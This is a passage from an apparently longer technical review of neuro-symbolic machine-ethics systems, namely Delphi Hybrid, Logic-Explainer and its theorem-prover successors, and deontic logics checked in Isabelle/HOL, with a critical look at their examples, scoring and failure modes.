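The system then counts morally salient words in this material, using lists that Jiang and colleagues compiled from development examples and grouped by principle. Simple rules turn the counts into verdicts. One rule returns "neutral" if the event suggests protecting life more strongly than killing, because saving a life may justify the killing. Each principle has several implementations, which can disagree. In the bear example, one version of the killing rule returns a negative verdict and another a neutral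 one.

All the verdicts, from Delphi and from the rules, become nodes in a moral constraint graph. An edge joins two verdicts that clash because they differ on the same moral concept, because one should follow from the other but doesn't, or because their concepts fundamentally conflict.

### How the graph produces one answer

The system next decides which verdicts to keep. This is a maximum satisfiability problem, or MAX-SAT, in which a solver looks for the choice that satisfies as many conditions as possible when it can't satisfy all of them. Each verdict *i* has a variable *xᵢ*, which is 1 if the system keeps the verdict and 0 if it drops it. Each clashing pair has a variable *xᵢⱼ*, which can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two:

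```
maximise    Σ wᵢ·xᵢ  +  Σ xᵢⱼ
where       xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ,  and every x is 0 or 1
```

The first sum runs over all verdicts and the second over the clashing pairs, so the system scores *wᵢ* points for each verdict it keeps and one point for each clash it removes. The weight *wᵢ* is 3 for Delphi's verdict on the original event and on each paraphrase, and 1 for its verdict on each part and for each rule verdict. A majority vote among the remaining verdicts gives the final answer.

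A small invented case, with no paraphrases or parts, shows how much power this gives the rules. Delphi approves of an action, and *k* rule verdicts condemn it, each clashing with Delphi's verdict. If the system keeps Delphi's verdict and drops all the rule verdicts, it scores 3 for Delphi's verdict and *k* for the clashes removed, or 3 + *k*. If it drops Delphi's verdict and keeps the rule verdicts, it scores *k* for the rule verdicts and *k* for the clashes removed, or 2*k*.

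| Rule verdicts against Delphi | Score if Delphi's verdict stays | Score if it goes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Keep Delphi's verdict |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Keep Delphi's verdict |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | Drop Delphi's verdict |

So it takes four rule verdicts to guarantee that one of Delphi's verdicts is removed. With fewer than four, the formula does not determine which rule verdicts stay. While Delphi's verdict stays, keeping a rule verdict adds one point and its clash with Delphi subtracts one, so the score is 3 + *k* however many rule verdicts stay. With two rules, the solver could return Delphi's verdict alone, making the action acceptable, or all three verdicts, making the action wrong by two votes to one. Both solutions score 5, so the formula does not favor either.

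Paraphrases make Delphi harder to overrule. If Delphi also approves of one paraphrase, and that verdict conflicts with every rule too, keeping its two verdicts scores 6 + 2*k* and dropping them scores 3*k*, so it takes at least seven rule verdicts to overrule Delphi.

The principles are therefore advisory. In a logic program, a deontic rule such as "do not kill" would normally hold unless a stated exception applied. In Delphi Hybrid, a single correct finding that an action is a killing can never overturn Delphi's approval. The principles are also unranked, so a verdict from "obey the law" counts as much as one from "do not kill". Jiang and colleagues set the balance between rules and model by testing which weights worked well on development data. In the case of Dana's lie, by contrast, somebody had to decide openly that preventing serious harm outranks honesty.

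### "Mass genocide for greater good"

Jiang and colleagues show a complete graph for the query "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi had judged to be neutral. The graph has 11 verdicts:

| Source | Judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | the original query | neutral |
| Delphi | two paraphrases | negative, negative |
| Delphi | "mass genocide" | negative |
| Delphi | "achieve a greater good" | positive |
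| Rule: do not kill | two implementations | negative, negative |
| Rule: moral impartiality | two implementations | negative, negative |
| Rule: moral valency | two implementations | negative, negative |

The last rule presumably depends on whether the salient words are mostly good or bad. The final answer is correctly negative. The graph also makes the original mistake easier to understand than the answer "neutral" alone does, because it shows that Delphi condemned genocide and approved of the "greater good" when it judged each separately.

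But the rules were probably not needed in this example, because the improvement could have come entirely from asking Delphi several times. Without the rules' six verdicts, three of Delphi's remaining five are still negative, so a majority vote would have corrected the error. Adding a few words to the query, as in "mass genocide in the name of the greater good", was enough to change Delphi's verdict.

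Deleting the rule against killing would not change the system's rejection of genocide, since nine of the 11 verdicts are negative and only two come from that rule. An auditor who reads the graph may wrongly conclude that the rule decided the answer. The auditor can work this out from the graph, which is an advantage over an explanation in prose. But the graph does not explain why Delphi gave any of its own verdicts, some of which carry three times the weight of a rule.

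### Accuracy on hard and ordinary queries

For the main test, Jiang and colleagues collected morally charged queries from the public website that were difficult for Delphi. Five annotators judged each query, and the majority answer counted as correct. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on these queries but 2.0% less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because they expect a more interpretable system to lose accuracy.

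The gain is modest, and the choice of queries favoured the hybrid. If researchers select questions because one model struggles with them, almost any change to that model could improve the score. The loss on ordinary questions is smaller, but a public system would presumably receive far more ordinary questions, such as those about phone calls, than questions about genocide. Comparing Delphi with the complete hybrid also doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gert's principles and how much from the paraphrases.

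The researchers scored queries on which all five annotators agreed separately from those on which they disagreed. If all five condemn an action that Delphi accepts, correcting Delphi's verdict is probably an improvement. But when the annotators split three to two, accuracy only means matching the majority, and a system that gave the other answer did not necessarily reason badly. The researchers also merged neutral and positive verdicts, so the scores measured only whether the system could tell wrong actions from all others.

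### Where counting words goes wrong

Counting words is a crude way to match a rule to a case. Fraser and colleagues mention "killing time" as one of the many exceptions that a rule against killing would need. If "kill" is on the list of salient words, killing time at an airport counts towards a violation, and so does refusing to kill a prisoner. COMET's inferences may add words that suggest there was no violation, but a word count still doesn't record who did what to whom or whether it happened.

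The opposite error, missing a rule that applies, is also possible. In Dana's case, the sentence "telling Colin that Mira has left town" contains no word for deception. The rule against deceiving would apply only if COMET inferred that Dana wanted to mislead Colin, which is unlikely because nothing in the sentence indicates that Mira is still in town. Matching words by similarity of meaning would catch more synonyms but would not supply that missing fact.

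Counts are also a poor measure of moral weight. The rule that excuses a killing compares how strongly the words suggest protection with how strongly they suggest killing. The result depends on what COMET generates, and five mentions of protection do not mean that five lives are at stake.

Each rule has a low weight, so one false match cannot overturn Delphi's verdict on its own. But one misread word can affect several rules at once, because each principle has more than one implementation and all of them use the same kind of word count. If "killing time" triggers two versions of the killing rule and two versions of the valency rule, those four verdicts are enough to remove a correct verdict from Delphi in the simple case above. Majority voting is less useful here because the rules' errors are not independent.

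Delphi itself often does better with figurative language. It labeled riding on someone's coat-tails as wrong but doing so "as you learn the ropes" as okay. However, it mislabeled telling someone to "break a leg" as rude.

### Why the system starts from a learned model

Jiang and colleagues started from a learned model because they think systems made only of rules break down on the variety of real situations. Early AI researchers tried to write intelligence down as logic and largely failed, while systems that learn from examples succeeded. Moral rules also conflict. For example, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting loved ones when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings.

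Jiang and colleagues made this argument more strongly in 2022, when they wrote that people can understand and follow abstract instructions and that AI "at least in its current form, cannot". By 2025, they said only that applying abstract rules was challenging for AI. Current language models follow written instructions far better than the models of 2022, and a system built today is unlikely to match rules by counting words. The problem of conflicting norms remains, but Delphi Hybrid does not solve it either. Gert's test for exceptions is whether people could publicly accept a kind of violation, and Delphi Hybrid replaces this test with a vote.

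Their second argument is that researchers who write moral rules into a system impose their own values on it, whereas a model that learns from many people's judgements leaves less to the researchers' discretion. The hybrid gives up some of this advantage. Jiang and colleagues stress that they do not endorse Gert's theory and that other sets of rules would also work, but someone still chose the principles, the salient words and the weights, and different choices could produce different verdicts.

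They justify the combination by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that moral principles could be found by studying many people's judgements. Rawls later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles correcting judgements and judgements correcting principles, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Delphi Hybrid imitates this process only within a single query. The solver drops a verdict that doesn't fit, but neither Delphi nor the rules change, so the same conflict will come up again.

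### Whether crowd judgements can be a source of ethics

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reject the whole project of predicting moral judgements from text. Their criticism is of Delphi, but most of it also applies to the hybrid, because the hybrid's most heavily weighted verdicts still come from Delphi.

Some of their objections concern the data. A phrase such as "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out almost everything that would matter in a real case. The labels also mix morality with prudence and convention. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. When Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi on 16 breaches of convention, it classified 11 as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral psychologists have recently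 found no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That may be right, but a person who asks whether something is wrong usually wants to know if it is worse than a breach of manners.

Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is to averaging moral judgements. A crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox can average close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check, but they argue that ethics has no such answer to converge on. Majorities have accepted slavery, and many people in parts of Europe still hold hostile views of Roma. A model trained on such judgements would repeat them as verdicts. Moral views improve through argument and dissent, but an averaged label has no identifiable person behind it to argue with. For the same reason, it is unclear who would be accountable if a verdict caused harm. The researchers would rather build in specific safeguards, as car makers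 fit seat belts, than have machines do moral reasoning.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* partly defends crowdsourcing. It attributes Delphi's failures to the model's poor grasp of which details in a prompt matter, rather than to crowdsourcing itself. On easy questions, where most people judge reliably, a large majority is even more likely to be right than a typical individual. This answers the objection about genocide and jobs, since hardly any crowd would approve of genocide. It is a weaker answer to the Roma example, where the majority itself may be prejudiced.

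Jiang and colleagues' main reply to their critics is that Delphi is descriptive. It predicts that people think abandoning babies is bad, without itself asserting that it is bad. They also say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Talat and colleagues had anticipated this defence. They point out that Delphi returns "it's wrong" rather than the share of Americans who hold that view. They argue that a system that gives such answers to new questions is making moral judgements, whatever its designers intend. Fraser and colleagues give an example of how a single answer conceals disagreement. An early version of Delphi returned "It's murder" for "aborting a baby", and a later one returned "It's acceptable", although Americans were deeply divided on abortion throughout.

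The reply fits the hybrid even less well. Jiang and colleagues added principles so that the system could correct the crowd's errors, which makes the result at least partly prescriptive. Yet they tested it by comparing its verdicts with the majority view of five annotators. If a principle overruled a prejudice that most of the annotators shared, the resulting verdict would count as an error.

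## Proving that an act violates a moral principle

In Logic-Explainer, the verdict must follow from a moral principle by a readable proof, whereas in Delphi Hybrid the learned model can override a written principle. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) introduced Logic-Explainer, an early system built on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The system takes a short statement about a wrongful act, such as "I crushed the frog", names the moral principle that the act violates, and explains why. A solver checks whether the violation follows from the explanation. If it doesn't, GPT-3.5 has to revise the explanation.

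### The principles

The norm base covers six moral foundations from Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each has a few conditions for violating it, which Quan and colleagues based on a 2015 set of test scenarios from psychology. A person violates care by causing emotional harm to a human, or physical harm to a human or an animal. They violate fairness by cheating, free riding or reducing equality, and authority by disobeying or disrespecting bosses, judges, teachers, parents or institutions such as a courthouse.

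These conditions have no exceptions for acts done for a good reason. A vet who cuts into a frog to save its life arguably causes physical harm to an animal, just like someone who crushes one. The principles can also only establish violations, so nothing can count in an act's favour. The system could look for a foundation that Dana's lie to Colin violates, but it has no way to weigh the danger to Mira against that violation.

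### How the loop works

A separate program first labels who did what to whom. In the frog sentence, the agent is "I", the action is "crushed", and the patient (whoever undergoes the action) is "the frog". Delphi Hybrid's word counts lacked this information. GPT-3.5 then receives these roles, the principles and two worked examples, and drafts an explanation and a suspected violation. Given another prompt, GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into Prolog, a programming language of facts and rules that other researchers use to encode statutes.

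The solver searches for a proof by backward chaining, starting from the conclusion. To prove that an act violates care, it looks for a rule with that conclusion. The rule's conditions become new goals, and the search continues until it reaches facts from the statement. The solver tries all the violations in the norm base and returns the one with the best proof.

If the proved violation is the one GPT-3.5 predicted, Quan and colleagues count the explanation as valid, and the system deletes any premises the proof did not use. If the two differ, or if there is no proof, the system keeps only the premises the solver could use and prompts GPT-3.5 for missing facts. GPT-3.5 then predicts again which principle the act violates, and the system sends the revised explanation back to the solver. In the main experiment, the system revised an explanation up to three times.

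### The frog

For "I crushed the frog", the Prolog program includes these rules:

```
violate_care_physical(X, Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y).
compression(X)              :- crush(X).
pushing_force(X)            :- compression(X).
animal(X)                   :- frog(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The first rule, from the norm base, is that doing X to Y violates care if X is physical harm and Y is an animal. The other three, from the explanation, are that crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force, and frogs are animals.

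The solver can show that the frog is an animal, but no rule has physical harm as its conclusion, so ordinary Prolog could not complete the proof. Logic-Explainer instead uses NLProlog, a solver that Weber, Minervini and colleagues (2019) designed for answering questions about texts. Writers express the same relation in many ways, such as "is located in" and "lies in", and a solver that requires identical symbols would miss most of them. NLProlog therefore uses weak unification, which matches two predicates if their vectors (lists of numbers that represent how people use the words) point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

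Quan and colleagues report how similar three of the predicates are to *physical_harm*:

| Predicate | Similarity |
|---|---|
| *crush* | 0.672 |
| *compression* | 0.776 |
| *pushing_force* | 0.823 |

The solver picks the highest score and treats a pushing force as physical harm. Crushing is compression, which is a pushing force, so the act violates the principle of care.

The verdict is right, but the most important step, from a pushing force to physical harm, comes from the word vectors and appears in neither the norm base nor the explanation. The proof is therefore not strictly logically valid. The solver could also have argued more convincingly from the crushing of the frog, which obviously harms it. Most pushing forces harm nobody, yet the vectors link a pushing force to harm more strongly than they link crushing to harm.

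The example is weak evidence of what GPT-3.5 could work out by itself, because the frog and its explanation also appear in the prompt as a worked example. The prompt that shows GPT-3.5 how to write Prolog uses the same sentences, but it translates "Crush is compression" backwards, as *crush(X) :- compression(X)*, which means that every compression is a crushing. With that rule, the solver could not get from crushing to compression by exact matching, though weak unification might still connect the two words and so hide the mistake.

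### When a harmless act matches

Suppose, in an invented case, that someone writes "I massaged my dog". A model that has learned from the frog example might explain that massage is pressing, pressing is a pushing force, and dogs are animals:

```
pressing(X)      :- massage(X).
pushing_force(X) :- pressing(X).
animal(X)        :- dog(X).
```

The solver again matches *pushing_force* with *physical_harm* at 0.823 and proves that massaging a dog violates care. This is the same weak match as in the frog proof, so both proofs get the same score and no threshold could separate them.

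The explanation would count as valid only if GPT-3.5 also selected a violation of care. That is quite likely, because the prompt lists six violations and no option for an innocent act. The experiment could not have revealed this problem, since every test statement described something wrong.

Logic-Explainer uses two thresholds. A single match needs a similarity of at least 0.5. A proof's score is the product of its match scores and must exceed 0.13. Quan and colleagues chose these values because they gave the best results. The thresholds are permissive enough that a proof with three matches at 0.51 passes, with a score of 0.133, and so does one with nine matches at 0.8. If an act violates two principles, such as care and authority, the system reports the one with the higher-scoring proof. Its choice therefore depends on the similarity between words, not on how serious each violation is.

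The vectors add to the risk. Logic-Explainer uses GloVe, a set of ready-made vectors that reflect which words occur together. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, because opposites tend to appear in the same contexts. Moral vocabulary has many such pairs, like "obey" and "disobey", or "permitted" and "forbidden".

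NLProlog makes wrong matches even on factual questions, for which Weber and colleagues had trained its similarity measure. They examined 55 questions that it got wrong and a purely neural model got right. In 49% of these, NLProlog matched the wrong people, places or things, for example by choosing a record label only because it was from the artist's country. In another 22%, it found the right ones, but in a sentence that did not express the relation in question.

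One of Quan and colleagues' proofs contains an error of this kind. Someone has lifted their parents' credit cards, and the system proves a violation of authority. GPT-3.5 supplied the reasonable rule that lifting a credit card without permission is theft. To apply it, the solver matched "lifting credit card without permission" with the phrase "their credit cards", with a score of 0.81. The program also contains the fact *lifted*, but the proof never uses it. With the same rules, the solver could therefore prove theft even if the person had only mentioned their parents' credit cards. Three more weak matches, including one between "symbol of authority" and "authority figure", lower the final score to 0.296, which is still more than twice the threshold.

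An auditor can find this error by reading the proof. But the system is not fully auditable, because deleting *lifted* should remove the theft, but here it would not change the verdict.

### Filling in what is missing

Quan and colleagues illustrate the repair step with the statement "I left from the prison without checking out." GPT-3.5's first draft had two premises, that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out is a procedure for keeping everyone safe. The model labelled the act a possible violation of authority, but the solver found no proof because neither premise implies that leaving was disobedient.

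The system prompted GPT-3.5 for the missing facts and got seven sentences, some of them about rehabilitation, security risks and social stigma. Another was that leaving a prison without permission can be considered disobedience towards the guards and administrators. The proof succeeded with this premise. The system then discarded four sentences and kept the three about breaking prison rules, disobeying the staff, and challenging the legitimacy of the justice system.

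In the repair, GPT-3.5 also changed the story by adding "without permission". The statement does not mention permission, and the speaker may be a visitor who forgot to sign out. The solver cannot check whether the addition is true. The request for missing facts encourages such additions because it gives GPT-3.5 the suspected violation and asks for facts that would entail it, even when the suspected violation is wrong.

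### Valid explanations and correct answers

For the main test, Quan and colleagues took 166 easy and 145 hard statements from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral scenarios. Most are one-sentence confessions, such as "I ran a red light as I was late for a meeting." Three students in the UK labelled which moral foundation each act violated. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.7 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

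The comparison was with chain-of-thought prompting of GPT-3.5, without a solver. Quan and colleagues measured how many explanations were valid, and how well the systems named the violation. For the second they used F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged over the foundations:

| | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | F1, easy | F1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
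| Logic-Explainer, first draft | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| After 1 revision | 53.6% | 41.4% | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| After 2 revisions | 62.0% | 51.7% | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| After 3 revisions | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Humans | | | 85.1 | 83.4 |

The solver improved the validity of GPT-3.5's explanations far more than the correctness of its answers. On the hard statements, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid explanations by 23.5 points and F1 by 0.3 points. On the easy ones, the gains were 24.7 and 4.8 points. Averaged over both sets, Logic-Explainer reached an F1 of about 58, compared with 54 for chain-of-thought and 84 for humans.

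Quan and colleagues count an explanation as valid if the solver and GPT-3.5 identify the same violation. They do not check that result against the students' labels, so an explanation counts as valid even if both give liberty when the right answer is care. The two results are also not independent, because the solver works from premises that GPT-3.5 wrote and translated.

The solver also rejected explanations that most readers would accept. For "I encouraged the students to eat paint", GPT-3.5 explained that paint is toxic and can harm the body if swallowed, and named care as the violated principle. The solver found no proof, perhaps because no premise identified students as human. Human reviewers judged that about 82% of a sample of invalid explanations lacked only a plausible premise. The rest had no discernible argument. For example, one discussed sugar, diet and children's health in seven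 sentences and concluded that a parent who allowed ice cream at every meal had violated liberty.

The advantage over chain-of-thought is also partly due to the prompt. A little under half of the gain in validity was present before any revision. The worked example in Logic-Explainer's prompt consists of short definitions, such as "Compression is a pushing force", which are easy to turn into Prolog rules. The chain-of-thought example explains in ordinary prose that animals should be treated carefully. An explanation in that style may be just as good but yield few rules that the solver can use.

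Some valid explanations contained a premise that the proof did not need. Between the first drafts and the third revision, their share fell from 86.6% to 4.6% for easy statements and from 78.3% to 6.2% for hard ones. Shorter explanations are easier to check, but the drop is not surprising, because the system deletes the unused premises that the measure counts.

Current models are probably much better at naming the violation. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick identify five moral foundations in tweets, Reddit comments and news. The models typically ranked among the best quarter of human annotators, though the scores are not comparable with those in the Logic-Explainer study, which used different texts and a different measure. The models missed fewer moral concerns than people did (19% against 53%) but more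 often found one where there was none (16% against 10%). Such false positives could lead a system like Logic-Explainer to "prove" that a harmless act violates a moral principle.

### A corpus of checked explanations

Quan and colleagues also used the system to build ExplainEthics, a corpus of all 311 statements with their violations and an explanation for each. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct foundation, so it only had to find premises that led to it. The solver verified 247 explanations (79%) within four iterations, and the researchers completed the other 64 by hand. When GPT-3.5 had to name the violation itself, about 60% of explanations were valid after three revisions.

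The corpus could be useful for training or testing models on structured moral arguments. But every explanation in it was written to reach a known conclusion, so it contains no examples of arguments that change someone's mind or of acts that turn out to be innocent.

### What the successors changed

The same researchers soon abandoned matching by word similarity. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) replaced NLProlog with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that does not accept two predicates as equivalent just because their words are similar. To get from "violin" to "instrument", the explanation has to include the premise that a violin is an instrument. In the frog case, it would have to state that a pushing force is physical harm, and a reader could then dispute that premise. The new system,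 Explanation-Refiner, also gives the language model the exact step at which a proof failed.

They tested it on everyday descriptions and science questions, not on ethics. With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose from 36% to 84% on the easiest of three datasets and from 2% to 37% on the hardest. People then checked the refined explanations and found nearly all of them true, but a few overgeneralised. One included the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. Other explanations were valid only because they repeated what they were supposed to prove.

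Exact matching does not remove translation errors. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino et al., 2025) therefore adds two checks before the proof. In the first, the prover tries to derive "False" from the premises to test whether they contradict each other. In the second, a language model looks for quantifiers that are too broad, as in "all animals are mammals". With DeepSeek-V3, the new version produced valid explanations for 95% of the easiest examples and 73% of the hardest, up from 69% and 31% with Explanation-Refiner.

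The researchers also tested the system without the quantifier check. Slightly more explanations then passed the prover on two of the three datasets. But when people read a sample of the formulas, they found that the share with quantifier errors had risen by 6 to 10 percentage points. The prover's results alone would not have shown that the check was useful.

Later work made the loop more general. *PEIRCE* (2025) is a modular framework in which developers can combine a language model with different critics. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) applied the method to ethics again, using deontic logics on bioethical cases.

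## Deontic logics and a theorem prover applied to bioethics

In January 2026, Farjami and colleagues released a work-in-progress study that kept the loop in which a language model revises an explanation until Isabelle/HOL accepts it. Earlier versions used first-order logic, which has no special symbols for duties. Farjami and colleagues ran the same arguments in first-order logic and in three deontic logics, and the number that passed varied widely between logics.

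### What a deontic logic adds

First-order logic describes things, their properties and their relations. If a student is obliged to submit an assignment, anyone would infer that the student is also permitted to submit it. But first-order logic treats *obliged* and *permitted* as different labels, so the inference fails without a premise that connects them.

The system KD, also known as standard deontic logic, includes the connection. It has an operator O, where *O p* means that *p* is obligatory. Permission, *P p*, is short for *¬O ¬p*: an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. KD takes its name from two axioms:

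```
K:  O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
D:  O p → P p
```

Axiom K is the principle that if it is obligatory that *p* implies *q*, and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory. Axiom D is the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Logicians usually interpret these formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, some of them morally acceptable. *O p* (*p* is obligatory) is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, and *P p* (*p* is permitted) is true if *p* holds in at least one. Axiom D then amounts to assuming that there is always an acceptable world.

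That assumption causes trouble when duties conflict. Suppose a doctor ought to treat a patient in order to save a life, and ought not to treat the same patient because the patient refuses:

```
1.  O treat         premise
2.  O ¬treat        premise
3.  ¬O ¬treat       from 1, by axiom D
4.  contradiction   from 2 and 3
```

A prover can derive anything from line 4, including any claim about what the doctor ought to do. Dropping axiom D does not help much. No world contains both treatment and no treatment, so the two premises would leave no acceptable worlds. Every statement would then be trivially true in all acceptable worlds, which would make every act obligatory.

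### Duties that arise when someone breaks another duty

KD can also produce a contradiction from a story without any moral conflict. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave an example with four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

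The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone has violated another obligation. Duties to apologise or pay compensation are of this kind. The four statements are plainly consistent, but a natural translation into KD is not:

```
O go
O(go → tell)
¬go → O ¬tell
¬go
```

The first two lines give *O tell* by axiom K. The last two give *O ¬tell*, and axiom D makes the two obligations contradictory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a similar story about a broken promise and shows why rewording the formulas doesn't solve the problem. If the second line becomes *go → O tell*, it follows from *¬go* alone, because an if-statement with a false condition is true in this logic. If the third becomes *O(¬go → ¬tell)*, it follows from *O go*. Either change makes one of Chisholm's statements redundant, although each clearly adds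 something.

Real regulations contain the same pattern. In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, Benzmüller and Parent (2018) took two rules from EU data protection law: companies must process personal data lawfully, and they must erase any data they process unlawfully. They added a contractual duty to keep lawfully processed data, and the fact that a company had processed data unlawfully. In KD, automated provers derived that the company ought to erase the data and ought to keep it, as well as the unrelated conclusion that it ought to kill the boss.

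### Two logics for conditional duties

Conditional deontic logics have an operator with two places. *O(q/p)* means that *q* is obligatory given *p*. Farjami and colleagues used two such logics.

The first, DDLE, is the philosopher Lennart Åqvist's system E. It ranks worlds from better to worse, and *O(q/p)* is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds among those where *p* holds. Chisholm's story fits this ranking:

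| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goes, and tells the neighbours he is coming |
| 2 | Stays at home and says nothing |
| 3 | Goes without telling them |
| 4 | Stays at home but says he is coming |

In the best world, Jones goes and tells the neighbours that he is coming. In the best of the worlds where he stays at home, he says nothing. All three obligations therefore hold and are consistent with his staying at home. However, even if he stays at home, his unconditional obligation is still to tell the neighbours that he is coming, because he does so in the best world overall. DDLE does not automatically turn a conditional duty into an unconditional one when its condition comes true.

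José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed their system to make that step. It separates what a person ideally ought to do from what they actually ought to do, given the settled facts. In the example, once Jones has firmly decided to stay at home, he has an actual obligation not to tell the neighbours that he is coming, though ideally he ought to go and tell them. The step from a conditional duty and a settled fact to an actual duty is called factual detachment. It requires that the person can still either fulfil the duty or violate it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that Carmo and Jones leave unclear which obligation should guide a person who can't satisfy both.

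When Benzmüller and Parent switched from KD to the Carmo-Jones system and left the data protection rules unchanged, the provers no longer derived that the company should keep the data or kill the boss. But the system has a serious flaw of its own. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proved that once someone violates a duty, completely unrelated acts become obligatory. With robbing a bank as the unrelated act, the proof runs as follows:

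1. Jones ought to go.
2. A duty persists in any narrower set of cases where it is still possible to fulfil it. So Jones ought to go even if we consider only the cases in which he goes or does not rob a bank.
3. A duty within a narrower set of cases becomes, across all cases, a duty either to fulfil it or to be outside that set. The only way to be outside this set is to stay at home and rob a bank. So Jones ought to go or rob a bank.
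4. By the rule used in step 2, this duty persists if he does not go.
5. If he does not go, the only way to fulfil it is to rob a bank. So if Jones does not go, he ought to rob a bank.

*Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) presents the version of the logic that Farjami and colleagues cite. That version contains all the rules this proof needs, so the proof also applies to the example of killing the boss. Benzmüller and Parent had asked only whether killing the boss was obligatory unconditionally. The logic implies that it is obligatory given that the company has processed data unlawfully, as long as it is possible.

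Carmo and Jones revised their system in 2022, but a milder form of the problem remains. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) imagines a student who ought to get an A if the grade is A or B, and a C if the grade is C or D. The revised system implies that if the student can't get an A but can still get a B, C or D, they ought to get a C. Kjos-Hanssen checked the argument in Lean, another proof assistant.

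### One prover for several logics

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a method that reuses existing theorem provers, since writing a separate one for every deontic logic would be slow. LogiKEy defines each deontic logic inside higher-order logic, which can express general statements about properties as well as individual things. The prover Isabelle/HOL already works in higher-order logic.

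A sentence such as "the doctor treats the patient" becomes a property of worlds, true of some and false of others. The obligation operator of KD is then an abbreviation:

```
(O φ)(w)  =  for every world v:  if v is acceptable from w, then φ(v)
```

One more line requires every world to have at least one acceptable world, which gives axiom D. For DDLE, the definition uses a ranking of worlds instead, and the whole logic takes about 30 lines of code. A user changes the logic by importing a different file. Isabelle's usual tools still work, including Sledgehammer, which calls automatic provers, and Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples.

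Benzmüller and colleagues proved that the translations of DDLE and the Carmo-Jones system are faithful: a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. A faithful translation also preserves the original logic's flaws, such as letting one derive a duty to rob a bank.

### From a moral argument to a proof

Each test item has premises, a hypothesis and an explanation that is supposed to lead from the premises to the hypothesis. Farjami and colleagues process each item in four stages.

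First, a language model formalises the sentences. In KD, it represents each basic action by a letter, so that "You must stop the car" becomes *O p*. The prompt instructs it to reuse a letter whenever another sentence refers to the same action or concept. The model therefore matches the rules at this stage, and the prover cannot check whether two phrases with the same letter mean the same thing.

Isabelle then checks that the formulas are well formed and, as in the previous version of the system, that they do not contradict each other. In the third stage, the model drafts a proof and Isabelle tries to complete it. If a step fails, the model receives that step, looks for the gap and rewrites the explanation. It can do this up to three times.

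The consistency check makes moral conflicts awkward to express in KD. If a model translates a reason to treat as *O treat* and a reason not to treat as *O ¬treat*, the argument fails the check before Isabelle attempts a proof. The model then has to represent the reasons in another, usually less informative, way.

### The patient with a fever

In the paper's main example, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. Further premises are that one should respect other people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that the doctor ought to give the treatment.

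The explanation starts from two prima facie reasons, which count for or against an act but can lose their force. The patient's refusal is normally a reason not to treat, and the benefit of treatment is a reason to treat. But a severely confused patient can't make an autonomous decision, so this refusal does not count. Philosophers say the confusion undercuts the reason not to treat. This differs from Dana's lie, where honesty still counted but preventing serious harm outranked it.

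None of the four logics has a symbol for "is a reason for". In first-order logic, GPT-4o turned the phrase into a predicate. In KD, it used a single letter for a whole claim such as "the refusal is a reason not to treat", which the logic doesn't connect to an obligation. In DDLE, it began with a conditional duty but reduced this to a single letter when it revised the explanation. None of these versions led to a valid explanation.

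Only the Carmo-Jones version succeeded. GPT-4o represented both reasons as conditional duties. After a failed proof, it added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide the life-saving treatment takes precedence. With readable names in place of the paper's symbols, the three rules are roughly:

```
O(¬treat / refuses)
O(treat / life_saving)
O(treat / refusal_not_autonomous)
```

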